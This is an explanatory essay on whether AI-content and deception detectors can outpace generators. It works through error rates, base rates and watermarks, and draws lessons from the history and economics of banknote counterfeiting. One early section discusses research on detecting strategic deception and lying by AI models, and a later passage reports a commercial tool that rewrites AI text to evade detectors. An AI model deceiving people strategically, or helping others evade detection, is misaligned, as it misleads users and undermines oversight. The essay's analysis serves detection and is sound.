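# Whether detectors of deceptive or synthetic AI output can stay ahead of generators

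## What detection must achieve to count as staying ahead

A generator is an AI system that learns the patterns in a large body of examples and produces new text, images, audio or video that resemble them. A detector is a procedure, usually software, that scores how likely an item is to be AI-made or deceptive. Teachers run essays through detectors, forensic analysts use them on pictures and recordings, and review sites want to know whether real customers wrote their reviews.

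*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency NIST, describes a constant cat-and-mouse game in which generators improve and adversaries learn to avoid each new detection method. Whether detectors can keep up over many years depends partly on how we define keeping up, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to define it.

### Two things to detect

Much of the work on detection concerns synthetic content passed off as genuine. NIST counts as synthetic any information that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, and notes that much of it does no harm. The harm at issue here comes from deception, as when a student hands in a machine-written essay as their own or someone presents an invented photograph as news. Content can also be partly synthetic. A photograph in which AI has removed one object and filled the gap is still mostly real, and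 an essay may have a machine's outline and a human's sentences, or the reverse. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a text detector's error rates have no clear meaning until someone defines "AI-generated". Genuine content can still mislead, as when an untouched photograph carries a false caption.

A separate line of research looks for statements by an AI model that conflict with what the model has reason to believe. In this work, everyone knows that a machine produced the words, and the question is whether they are honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model that is merely wrong, or that hallucinates (produces fluent invention), does not meet that definition, and it is unclear whether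 a model playing a deceitful character does. Lying is a simpler notion, in which the model states something it believes to be false, whatever the purpose.

The two targets differ most in how well anyone can measure success. Testing a detector requires examples whose true class the tester knows. For machine-written text, these are easy to make. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and had four language models each write a matching set. For deception, labeling an example means making a claim about a model's beliefs and aims, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the examples of strategic deception they need. A lie detector's measured error rate therefore depends on labels that a reasonable critic could dispute.

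### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a detector's scores into verdicts, someone must choose a threshold, the score at or above which the detector flags an item. Suppose an instructor has ten essays, five by students and five by a generator, and a detector scores each between 0 and 1. The students' essays score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and the generated essays score 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of fakes that it misses. Both rates depend on the threshold the instructor chooses.

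| Threshold | Student essays flagged | False-positive rate | Machine essays missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold classifies every essay correctly, because one student's essay scores higher than two of the machine's. Any threshold low enough to catch those two also flags the student's essay, and raising it enough to clear the student means missing both.

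AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates fake items from genuine ones, without depending on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten essays make 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine essay, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88.

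AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a detector in use runs at one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can miss very different numbers of fakes when an institution tolerates almost no false accusations. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose setting a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the institution will accept, then adjusting each detector's threshold to meet it and comparing how many fakes each one misses.

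A cap also avoids the problem that raw scores have no common scale. In the same tests, an open-source detector built on the language model RoBERTa flagged about 90% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.9, while Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of them at 0.5. A score of 0.9 therefore need not mean a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text. Schnell makes the same point about an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" on a screen. The number might be a rescaled model score, a percentile, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-written. Even a calibrated probability would hold only for a population with the same share of fakes as the one used to calibrate it.

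### What a flag is worth

That share is the base rate, the proportion of fakes among all the items checked, and it matters more than most people expect. Error rates describe how a detector behaves when the truth is already known. The person looking at a flagged item has the reverse problem. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, the chance that a flagged item really is fake is

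$$\Pr(\text{fake} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a false-negative rate of 1% is very good. Jabarian and Imas measured roughly that performance for Pangram when false positives were capped at 0.5%. If 1% of 20,000 items are fake, such a detector flags 198 of the 200 fakes and 99 of the 19,800 genuine items. A third of its 297 flags therefore fall on innocent authors.

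The European Central Bank press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 14 counterfeits were found per million genuine notes in 2025. That figure counts a year's finds, so it is only a stand-in for the share of fakes in a given pile of notes. If fakes were that rare, the same detector would catch practically all 14 fakes in a million items and wrongly flag about 5,000 genuine ones. Only about 0.3% of its flags would be right. For even half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 72,000.

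The same effect appears with less extreme numbers. Schnell gives the example of a weaker detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays and misses 5% of machine-written ones. Its flags are right 95% of the time when half of all essays are machine-written, but only 16% of the time when one in a hundred is. Base rates can also reverse the choice between two real systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-image detectors, compared a single detector with an ensemble that combines several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct and only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

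When half of all items are fake, the detector with 0.5% and 1% errors is right in more than 99% of its flags. When fakes are rare enough, most of its flags are false alarms, and successful detection is one of the things that could make fakes rare. Over many years, a high share of false alarms may therefore be a sign of either trouble or success, and we can't tell which from the flags alone.

What happens after a detector flags something matters at least as much as how often the flag is wrong. The ECB advises anyone with a suspicious banknote to compare it with one known to be genuine, which takes a few seconds and accuses nobody. There is no such reference copy for a student's work. Schnell suggests that instructors gather new evidence, for instance by asking the student to defend the argument or apply it to a fresh example. This takes time, and the results can depend on the student's nerves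 and verbal fluency, but the case doesn't rest entirely on one score.

With a base rate of 1%, an item that the very good detector leaves unflagged has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being fake, so people would be right to trust it more. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, call it a paradox that as a detector improves, people place more confidence in it, so its rare misses can do more damage.

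### Traces and marks

Everything so far applies to any detector, whatever evidence it uses. Passive detection judges an item by traces that nobody put there to aid detection. In a picture, these may be mismatched reflections in the two eyes or a faint statistical pattern that a type of generator leaves in the pixels. In text, they may be unusually predictable word choices. Authentication checks an item for a mark or record that somebody deliberately attached to it.

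Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, observes that nothing prevents a generator's output from coming arbitrarily close to natural content, so a test that relies on leftover differences becomes less reliable as generators improve. A deliberate mark avoids this weakness because its maker can keep adding it as the generator gets better. However, somebody has to apply the mark, and Young and colleagues note that malicious content from open-source models will not carry one. An adversary may also try to remove the mark.

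A mark can identify either genuine items or artificial ones. Security features identify genuine banknotes, and cryptographic signatures that a camera adds when it takes a photograph identify genuine photographs. AI watermarks, hidden signals that a generator adds to its own output, identify artificial items. A euro note without its security features is a fake, and the ECB reports that most counterfeits have either no such features or very poor imitations. But a picture without an AI watermark may still be artificial. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for a tool that looks for the company's SynthID watermark, warns that an image without the mark could have come from another company's AI system, and that heavy alteration can make the mark undetectable.

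How much a missing mark reveals depends on how many of the items that should carry it do. Suppose half of a batch of images are AI-made and no marks are forged. If 60% of the AI images carry a readable watermark, 29% of the images without one are still fake. Suppose instead that the mark goes on genuine photographs, but only 10% of them carry it. Then 53% of the unmarked images are fake, barely more than the 50% in the whole batch. A missing mark is strong evidence of a fake only when nearly every genuine item bears the mark, as with banknotes. NIST similarly says that the absence of provenance data (the recorded history of a file) could become a signal if such data were widespread, at least where people would expect to find it.

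The attacker's task also depends on whether the mark is on genuine or AI-generated content. A forger has to copy a mark on genuine content, which its designers made hard to copy, but can evade a mark on AI-generated content by removing it or using a generator that never added it. Someone can also put an AI mark on a real photograph to discredit it, which is one of the "reversal" attacks that Young and colleagues describe.

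Ordinary viewers can misread a missing label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the others more credible, even after the experimenters have explained the labelling policy. Watermarking only some synthetic images could therefore make unmarked fakes more believable. Signing only some authentic pictures carries the opposite risk, that people dismiss the unsigned ones. Young and colleagues give this risk as a reason for more research and public education.

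### The test for staying ahead

Detection stays ahead if it keeps the harm from fakes tolerable, without requiring too much checking or causing too many false accusations, even after the people making fakes have adapted to it. Perfection is a poor standard because any detector whose scores for real and fake items overlap will make some errors.

The harm fakes cause depends on how many get through and how much damage each one does, as well as on the detector's miss rate. If a detector stops 99% of fakes, but cheap generation lets their makers send out a hundred times as many, the same number get through as with no detector. A mediocre detector may be enough where each fake is expensive to make or does little damage.

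The rarer AI passages are, the more it costs to find each one. Jabarian and Imas estimate that Pangram costs about 2.3 cents per correctly flagged passage, less than half the figure for the most expensive rival they tested. They divide the fee for one check by the share of AI passages the detector catches, which in effect assumes that every passage checked is AI-written. If one in a hundred is, the fees come to about $2.30 for each AI passage found. If 14 in a million are, the fees come to about $1,600, and there are about 360 wrongly flagged passages for each AI passage, which add further costs to deal with.

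Published accuracy figures leave out the condition about adaptation more often than any other. GPTZero, another commercial detector in the same study, missed at most 7% of the AI passages in any genre, but it missed around half or more in most genres after a tool sold for evading detectors had rewritten the passages. Pangram did much better against the same tool, but Jabarian and Imas do not expect their results to stay constant and recommend repeated public audits.

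Few AI detectors have a record long enough to show whether they can stay ahead of generators. Banknotes are a useful comparison because issuers and counterfeiters have been adapting to each other for more than two centuries, through several major changes in copying technology. Central banks have also measured the results as the number of counterfeits found per million genuine notes.

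## How banknote designs answered new ways of copying

A security feature is a property of a genuine banknote that is easy to check and hard to copy. How hard a feature is to copy depends on the equipment counterfeiters can get. Since the 1790s, that equipment has gone from the engraver's tools to cameras, offset presses, colour photocopiers and home computers.

### The small notes of 1797

In February 1797, a surprise French attack set off a run on Britain's banks, and the government stopped the Bank of England from exchanging its notes for gold. To make up for a shortage of coins, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. *Inimitable notes* (Adam, 2023) points out that the smallest note until then had been for £5, worth over £500 today, so many of the people who now had to use paper money hardly knew what a banknote looked like. The suspension of gold payments, known as the Restriction,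 lasted until 1821.

The notes gave these people little help in spotting forgeries. The Bank printed them in black from engraved copper plates, which wore out after a few hundred to several thousand impressions. Nobody could yet duplicate a plate by machine, so a team of engravers cut new ones by hand and sharpened the lines of old ones. According to the Bank of England's short history of its notes, the printers made about 2,000 notes a day before they moved into the Bank in 1791. By 1800 they were making about 15,000 a day of the £1 and £2 notes alone. Jury reports in *Printing the inimitable* that people at the time generally thought genuine notes varied more in quality than forgeries did.

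That left even an expert with almost no way to detect a forgery. Crosby's *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery* recounts that Garnet Terry, the Bank's own engraver, told a court he could swear that certain £2 notes were forged only because of a single mark that the Bank changed every month. The Bank also made false accusations. A Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online reprints an 1818 apology to a Mr Burnett of Portsmouth, whose genuine £1 note the Bank had stamped as a forgery. The cashier blamed "the hurry and multiplicity of business".

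An engraver with a copper plate and a press could reproduce everything printed on such a note. Jury puts the number of forged notes detected at 3,000 in 1803 and 31,000 in 1817. A table laid before Parliament and reprinted in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition shows only four prosecutions for forgery in the fourteen years before 1797. Between 1797 and 1821 the Bank prosecuted more than 2,000 people, according to the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007). Most had passed forged notes rather than made them.

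The number of them who died is less certain. The Bank's website uses the usual figure, "more than 300", for two different counts. Adam gives it as the number of people sentenced to death between 1797 and 1817, while the Bank of England's *Counterfeit and imitation notes* gives it as the number hanged between 1797 and 1821. British Notes' *The Search for the Inimitable Note* counts 313 hanged by 1818.

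The confusion may have begun with the figures for 1817. Crosby reports 142 prosecutions that year, with 95 convictions and 32 executions. The table laid before Parliament instead lists 95 convictions for possessing forged notes and 32 capital convictions, meaning death sentences. The Crown spared many people sentenced to death. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP named Bennet told the Commons in 1821 that 207 of the 501 people convicted of forgery between 1805 and 1818 had been hanged, though his total may include forgers of other documents. McGowen (2007), in *Managing the Gallows*, searched the Bank's archives for a count of executions and found that the Bank had refrained from keeping one. Three hundred hangings by 1821 is therefore possible, but the evidence better supports three hundred death sentences by 1817.

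### The search for an inimitable note

The Bank's critics thought that a better design would have saved these lives, and inventors sent in plans for notes that nobody could copy. The Bank had its own engravers try to copy the promising ones, reasoning that a forger could imitate any note they could. In 1797 Alexander Tilloch, a London printer and publisher, submitted a cross-hatched design that was supposed to be impossible to reproduce by copper-plate engraving, but Terry, one of the Bank's engravers, copied it. The Bank considered about 37 more ideas between 1802 and 1809 and adopted none.

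A royal commission, whose members included the naturalist Joseph Banks and the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, reviewed the problem in 1818. Its report, printed in Hansard in January 1819, covers 108 projects sent to the Bank and letters from about seventy other people. The commissioners objected to a design if an ordinary engraver could imitate it quickly and cheaply, as was usually the case, but not merely because someone with great skill and expensive machinery could. They also thought it "utterly unsafe" to depend on any process whose main merit was secrecy.

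The commissioners worried that a new mark could do harm if it was only moderately hard to copy, because people would check for it and ignore the rest of the note. They also complained that the public often accepted "very miserable imitations". Sir James Mackintosh, the MP whose motion had led to the inquiry, found this complaint astonishing. He replied, in a debate also recorded in Hansard, that carelessness was one of the conditions of the problem and that a feature a hasty observer would miss was useless. Mackintosh was surely right, and his point rules out many ingenious designs.

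The entry that went furthest came from the printers Augustus Applegath and Edward Cowper. Their press printed a pattern on the front of a note and its exact mirror image on the back, in perfect alignment, and later versions used up to five colours. The Bank advanced them £1,200 and gave them a steam engine and rooms in its building. On 13 September 1821 the Bank's new engraver, Bawtree, showed a committee a copy of their latest five-colour note, and the project ended that day. Adam adds that the design had become too complicated to read easily.

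Accounts usually end with the Bank keeping its plain design and changing the paper instead, but the new paper may already have been in use while forgeries rose tenfold. Adam describes a new watermark, an image formed in the paper itself, with waved lines devised by the paper-maker William Brewer, which most counterfeiters would have found too complex and costly to attempt. According to British Notes, Parliament gave the Bank a monopoly on waved-line paper in 1801, and Mother Bedford quotes an announcement from that year that £1 and £2 notes would be on paper with "wavy or curved lines". McGowen notes that some early improvements to the notes reduced forgery only for a time.

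The epidemic more likely ended because the notes themselves disappeared. The Bank went back to paying in gold in 1821 and stopped issuing notes below £5. It also stopped prosecuting people for possessing forgeries. McGowen found that it revived the charge only briefly, with four cases in 1826, when small notes had returned during a financial crisis, and one in 1829. Lawmakers still treated the paper as worth protecting, and the *Forgery Act 1861* made it a crime to possess, without authority, a mould for paper with waving lines.

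### Cameras and coloured ink

Photography made it possible to copy an engraved banknote without an engraver's talent. In 1855, *Photographic Counterfeiting*, in Merchant's Magazine, relayed a report from Cincinnati that a trust company had accepted a photographed $10 bill on deposit. A bankers' committee had already asked the Boston photographer John Whipple to try copying a note with the crystallotype, a photograph printed from a glass negative. The committee's report, in Bankers' Magazine's *The Suppression of Counterfeiting* (1856), concluded that such a copy could pass even at the bank that had issued the original.

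The committee's remedy was to cover the paper with fine red lettering and print the note over it in black. Photographic plates of the time responded mainly to blue light, so red ink came out nearly as dark as black and spoiled the copy. But counterfeiters learned to remove the colour from a genuine note with chemicals, photograph the black design that remained, and print the colour onto the copy separately.

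So the printers needed a colour that would not come off. In 1857 Thomas Sterry Hunt, a chemist teaching in Québec, invented a green ink based on chromium oxide. Bank of Canada Museum's *It's all there in green and white* describes how an association of banks had chemists test it. The first, John Torrey, certified that nothing could destroy the ink without destroying the paper. Wolcott Gibbs then removed it by boiling a note in concentrated sulphuric acid. Charles Carney found a way to remove the green without affecting the rest of the note, and in August 1857 the association's executive committee voted unanimously not to recommend the ink.

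The laboratory had shown that the ink could fail, but American printers still used it on the federal notes of the Civil War, which became known as greenbacks. More than ten thousand kinds of notes had been circulating in the United States by the late 1850s, according to the historian Stephen Mihm in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations* (2004), too many for any shopkeeper to remember. Some counterfeiters simply printed the notes of banks that did not exist. The switch to a uniform national currency ended that practice, regardless of the ink.

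The Bank of England issued its first coloured note in 1928, according to its *Banknote design*, and kept some notes black and white until 1956. During the Second World War, the Nazi government had concentration-camp prisoners make millions of accurate copies of the black and white notes. The Bank responded by withdrawing every note above £5.

### Canada's colours and the foil patch

Offset printing transfers an image from a photographically prepared plate to a rubber roller and then to paper, and it can reproduce line work well and cheaply. Counterfeiters began copying Canada's 1954 notes in quantity after about thirteen years, and in 1973 more than 950 fake $50 notes were found for every million genuine ones. Moxley, Meubus and Brown (2007) recall in *The Canadian Journey*, a Bank of Canada account of its notes, that shops remained reluctant to take the $50 for many years.

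The Bank replaced the notes with a multicoloured series, Scenes of Canada, between 1969 and 1979. Each note had, beneath its main colour, a range of other tints that offset presses could not easily match. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, compare the rate of passed counterfeits (fakes that reached the public before anyone found them) before and after the change. The rate fell by 99% for the $5, $10 and $20 notes, 98% for the $50 and 93% for the $100.

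Quercioli and Smith measure these falls from each denomination's worst year, and counterfeiting might have dropped somewhat after a peak anyway. But the Bank introduced the five coloured notes one at a time between June 1970 and May 1976, and counterfeiting fell each time, so coincidence is a poor explanation. Quercioli and Smith think colour worked so well because people notice it without effort, which is what Mackintosh had asked for in 1819. They also say the effect was temporary.

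Colour photocopiers, which arrived in offices and copy shops in the 1980s, could reproduce tints. Counterfeiters had previously needed expert skills, costly equipment and a criminal network large enough to pay for both, but now they needed only access to the right machine. The Bank of Canada had anticipated this and, with the country's National Research Council, spent 16 years and millions of dollars developing a reflective foil patch that changed from gold to green when tilted. A copier records a note's colours under one light and from one angle, then prints them in toner that looks the same from every direction, so a copied patch does not change colour.

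The patch appeared first on the $50 note in December 1989 and later on all notes from $20 up. It kept counterfeiters away from the higher denominations for most of the 1990s. In 2001, at the start of a surge in Canadian counterfeiting, fake $100 notes appeared with good paper, fluorescent elements and an imitation of the patch. The police and banks eventually found more than 60,000 of them. Mihm argues that a fake is most likely to pass if it perfectly imitates a safeguard the public believes nobody can copy, which the commissioners of 1819 had also feared.

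### Scanners, printers and plastic

During the 1990s, scanners and inkjet printers let people copy banknotes at home. Quercioli and Smith cite US Secret Service figures showing that digital equipment produced 14% of the fake $20 notes that reached the American public in 1995, 88% in 1998 and 98.5% in 2004. For $100 notes the share was only 55% in 2004, since forgers of high-value notes could afford better methods. The United States had begun redesigning its notes in 1996, with larger off-centre portraits and numbers in colour-shifting ink.

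Some optical effects are too easy to copy, as Canada found. The Bank of Canada had planned to print its next series on layered plastic and paper with a coloured image inside, but the manufacturer withdrew its offer in December 1999. The Bank instead issued the $10 note of January 2001 on cotton paper, with an improvised substitute of three maple leaves in pale iridescent ink, a hidden number and simple fluorescent printing. Counterfeiters copied it in large numbers within about three years. The $20, $50 and $100 notes of 2004 had a watermark, a holographic stripe, and a thread woven in and out of the paper that used the colour-shifting material from the old foil patch. The Bank reissued the $10 note with the same features in 2005.

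Australia, meanwhile, replaced paper with polymer, a thin plastic film, for a $10 note issued in 1988. The note had a transparent window. A scanner records the window as the colour of whatever is behind it, and printing on office paper can't make the paper transparent. To copy the note properly, a counterfeiter needs to obtain suitable plastic and print on it while leaving part clear.

Britain switched its £5 note to polymer in September 2016 and its £10 note a year later. Each paper note stayed in use for some months afterwards, so the figures in the Bank of England's *Instances of counterfeits of the new polymer £5 and £10 banknotes* (2019) allow a comparison between counterfeits of the paper and polymer notes over partly the same period.

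| Note | Period | Counterfeits found | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper £5 | September 2016 to May 2017 | 918 | 102 |
| Polymer £5 | September 2016 to June 2019 | 46 | about 1.4 |
| Paper £10 | September 2017 to February 2018 | 11,039 | 1,840 |
| Polymer £10 | September 2017 to June 2019 | 63 | about 3 |

In April 2019, 284 million polymer £5 notes and just over a billion polymer £10 notes were in circulation, and the Bank described most of the fakes as very poor. The comparison probably overstates polymer's advantage a little, because anyone holding fake paper notes had a reason to spend them before the deadline, and banks were taking in and checking the old notes in bulk. But neither effect could plausibly explain a difference of several hundredfold in the £10 figures. A more serious doubt is that the polymer counts cover less than three years, and Canada's 1954 notes lasted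 far longer than that before counterfeiting became a problem.

### How long a feature lasts

The Bank of Canada used to issue a new series about every 15 years. Moxley and colleagues explain that counterfeiters make increasingly sophisticated copies of a design as they get to know it. Canada's 1954 notes lasted about 13 years and the foil patch about 12, which fits this explanation but fits almost as well with the idea that a feature lasts until cheaper or better copying equipment becomes available. The two are hard to separate because time passes in both cases. The look of US notes changed very little in the seventy years before 1996, which suggests that age alone does not ruin a design.

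People also check banknotes better when they know the design. Forgers did well in 1797 because the public did not know the new notes, and every redesign again leaves people less sure what a real note looks like. An issuer that changes its notes too often therefore loses some of the protection it gains from new designs.

The features that lasted longest, such as colour-shifting foil and see-through film, depend on what the note is made of. A camera, copier or scanner records only how a note looks and reproduces that in ordinary ink or toner. The protection is weakest against counterfeiters with an industrial plant. Quercioli and Smith describe $100 notes, which they attribute to North Korea, printed on bleached $1 bills by the same engraved-plate process as genuine notes. They say banks cannot detect these counterfeits.

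The history of banknotes offers only limited encouragement for detecting AI-made pictures or text, because a digital file has no paper or foil and can be copied exactly. Any digital equivalent of the polymer window has to rely on something else, such as a secret key that the forger does not have.

New banknote series also take years to prepare. The American redesign schedule begins with a $10 note in 2026 and does not reach the $100 until 2034. The European Central Bank chose motifs for two possible themes for its next euro notes in January 2025 and opened a design contest later that year. The Bank of England asked the public in July 2025 what its next series should depict. In only three years, from 1995 to 1998, home scanners and printers came to produce most counterfeit American $20 notes, so the designers of these new series have to plan for copying equipment that does not exist yet.

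## Counterfeiting rates and the economics that sets them

The number of counterfeits found each year per million genuine notes is a fairly good way to track counterfeiting of one currency over time. But it leaves out undetected fakes, and it can change even if counterfeiters do nothing different.

### What the rate measures

Estimates of the US counterfeiting rate depend heavily on the method. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) reports that the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, recorded $102 million in fakes passed to the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Genuine currency in circulation was about $2.3 trillion, so there were $44 of fakes per million dollars. But at least half of that currency is probably abroad, and nearly all the recorded fakes turned up in the US. If exactly half is abroad, the domestic rate is about $89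 per million.

Both of those figures cover a whole year's fakes. Investigators find that a counterfeit rarely survives more than a couple of transactions and lasts about a month, so far fewer are in use at any one time. Judson puts the most likely total at $15 million, or about one note in 80,000, and the maximum at $30 million, or one in 40,000. In the same year, the Federal Reserve's sorting found 7.6 suspected fakes per million $100 notes. None of these numbers is wrong, but using different measures for different countries could make their rates appear to differ tenfold.

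Different assumptions can also make counterfeiting appear to have changed. *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (U.S. Treasury, 2006) estimated that about one note in 10,000 was fake, eight times Judson's figure. It put the fakes inside the United States at roughly $28 million, and people there passed $56 million that year, which implies that a typical fake lasted six months. Judson's estimate implies less than two months. The value passed in the United States, relative to all currency in circulation, fell by about 40% between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve's sorting data suggest a bigger improvement for the $100 note, from 21 fakes per million in 2004 to fewer than 8 in 2023.

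The count also depends on how often notes pass through a sorting machine. According to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*, the cash industry finds the vast majority of fakes when it sorts notes, often after the fakes have been used only once. A fake kept in a drawer stays out of the statistics until someone spends it. Central banks' own sorting undercounts fakes because commercial banks and shops have already removed many of them. The Secret Service receives about thirty passed counterfeits for every one that the Federal Reserve finds.

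GAO's *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists further problems with counts of detected fakes. The Secret Service knew only about the fakes that people reported to it, so its figures partly reflected where its agents worked. The best fakes were the most likely to go uncounted. Better detection could raise the total without any increase in counterfeiting, and one large police raid could dominate a year's figures. Statisticians can deal with the last problem by counting notes seized before anyone spends them separately from notes passed into circulation. In 2019, bulk seizures removed 536,000 fake Bank of England notes, more than the 455,000 that turned up in circulation.

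The rate can also fall because people use less cash. Corbin, in *Getting Behind the Counterfeit Banknote Statistics*, points out that during the pandemic in 2020 people made fewer ordinary payments while the number of genuine notes surged in many countries. According to the Bank of England's *Banknote statistics*, counterfeits fell from 455,000 in 2019 to 190,000 in 2020, and the number of genuine notes grew by 15% in the year to February 2021. Even if the number of fakes had stayed the same, that growth would have cut the rate by about an eighth.

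For a shopkeeper, the chance that the next note is fake matters more than the number of fakes per note outstanding. Quercioli and Smith argue that, measured by that chance, the $100 was clearly the most counterfeited American note. The $20 has a worse reputation, but it changes hands much more often, which gives people more opportunities to pass and discover fakes.

### Recent rates in Europe and Britain

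| Notes | Year | Fakes found | Fakes per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 2025 | 444,000 | 14 |
| Bank of England | 2024 | 99,000 | about 21 |
| Bank of England | 2025 | 200,000 | about 41 |
| Scottish banks | 2024 | about 127,000 | 376 |
| Northern Irish banks | 2024 | about 2,900 | 19 |

The number of fake euro notes fell by a fifth in 2025, which implies a rate of about 18 per million the year before. The ECB calls the 2025 rate one of the lowest since the currency launched. €20 and €50 notes made up about 80% of the fakes.

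In England the number of fake banknotes doubled between 2024 and 2025. The trade body Retra (2026) reports that the 2024 count was the lowest in more than 30 years and that the 2025 total was still far below the 747,000 of 2012. Fake £20 notes made up most of the increase, rising from 87,000 to 178,000. The Bank of England credits the overall fall since 2019 to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police work and the move to electronic payments, but its figures can't be used to separate the effects of these causes.

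The rise in fake £10 notes also casts some doubt on how long polymer's early advantage will last. The Bank counted about 3,000 fake £10 notes of all designs in 2019 and about 15,000 in 2025. The paper £10 went out of use in 2018, so most of the 2025 fakes presumably imitated the polymer note.

Scottish notes had a much higher counterfeiting rate than the others. Figures from the industry body UK Finance imply that people found more fake Scottish notes in 2024 than fake Bank of England notes, although the Bank of England had about 14 times as many genuine notes in circulation. UK Finance gives no reason. Having commercial banks issue the notes cannot be the whole explanation, because commercial banks also issue notes in Northern Ireland, where the rate was only 19 per million. A single productive counterfeiter can also raise the rate more when fewer genuine notes are in circulation. A batch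 of 50,000 fakes would add about 147 per million to the Scottish rate but only 11 to the Bank of England rate. It is unclear whether something like this happened in 2024.

Many of the fakes that people accept are very poor. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports just under 68,000 counterfeit euro notes in German payments in 2025. Some had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and did not imitate any security features. Fakes of this kind used to be mainly €10 and €20 notes, but more of them are now €50 notes. The Bank of England allows film props to imitate its notes only if, among other conditions, they are at least 25% larger or smaller than real ones and do not show a banknote on both sides.

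American counterfeiters also succeed with bad copies. Nearly 90% of the fakes in denominations up to $20 are low-quality notes, usually from an inkjet printer or copier, and Judson thinks someone with minimal training could spot them by eye. Some shops spot them and take them anyway, because they would rather lose $20 than start a confrontation that might endanger staff or customers. A passed fake therefore does not always mean that nobody detected it.

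### Why people check some notes harder than others

The rate of 14 fakes per million is far lower than we might expect, given that notes marked "MovieMoney" can pass. Quercioli and Smith explain the low rates with a model of two linked contests. Counterfeiters try to fool the people they pay, and those people try to avoid accepting a fake that the next person will refuse.

In the model, a counterfeiter of a note with face value Δ chooses the quality *q* of the fakes, and higher quality costs more. Anyone who receives a note chooses how much effort *e* to put into checking it. They notice a fake with probability *v* = *V*(*e*, *q*), which rises with effort and falls with quality. If counterfeiters double the quality of their fakes, people need twice the effort to keep the same chance of noticing them.

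New counterfeiters enter the business as long as it pays. More fakes then circulate, people check harder, and profits fall until nobody else has a reason to enter. At that point,

$$\Delta\,x\,f(v) - c(q) - \ell = 0.$$

Here *x* is the number of notes a counterfeiter expects to make, and *f*(*v*) is the fraction that gets past the first recipient and the police, so the first term is the counterfeiter's revenue. The other two terms are the cost *c*(*q*) of making notes of quality *q* and the expected punishment ℓ, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

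The person checking a note faces a different calculation. They lose Δ only if somebody hands them a fake, they fail to notice it, and the next person or bank catches it. Let κ be the fraction of notes that are fake and δ the chance that the next recipient finds a fake. Each person then chooses effort to minimise

$$e + \kappa\,\bigl(1 - V(e,q)\bigr)\,\delta\,\Delta.$$

The minimum comes where a little more effort costs exactly as much as it saves, so 1 = κδΔ*V*<sub>e</sub>, where *V*<sub>e</sub> is the increase in the chance of noticing a fake from a little more effort. Quercioli and Smith write the effort needed to reach a given chance *v* as *q*χ(*v*), where χ rises more and more steeply. This makes *V*<sub>e</sub> equal to 1/*q*χ′(*v*). Rearranging gives the passed rate, the fraction of transactions in which someone discovers a passed fake:

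$$p = \kappa\delta = \frac{q\,\chi'(v)}{\Delta} = \frac{\text{marginal cost of checking}}{\text{value of the note}}.$$

Multiplying *p* by the number of times a note changes hands in a year gives the annual rate.

These equations explain why people check valuable notes more closely. If they checked a $100 note no more closely than a $5 note, a fake $100 would earn twenty times as much for the same work, so counterfeiters would switch to making them. As the fakes multiplied, people would look more closely at $100 notes until the extra profit was gone. If all fakes were equally good, a fake $10 would have to pass half as often as a fake $5. But counterfeiters make better fakes of more valuable notes, so the fraction that passes falls more slowly than that.

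In a simple version of the model with invented numbers, a counterfeiter expects to make 200 notes and faces an expected punishment worth $1,000, and the police seize nothing. The cost of quality is *q*² and χ(*v*) is proportional to *v*². Nobody forges notes worth $5 or less, because even if all 200 passed, they would bring in no more than the expected punishment.

| Face value | Chance of noticing a fake | Revenue from 200 notes | Spending on quality | Checking effort ($10 = 1) | Passed rate ($10 = 1) |
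|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | $1,200 | $200 | 1 | 1 |
| $20 | 60% | $1,600 | $600 | 3.9 | 1.30 |
| $50 | 72% | $2,800 | $1,800 | 9.7 | 1.08 |
| $100 | 76% | $4,800 | $3,800 | 15.7 | 0.83 |

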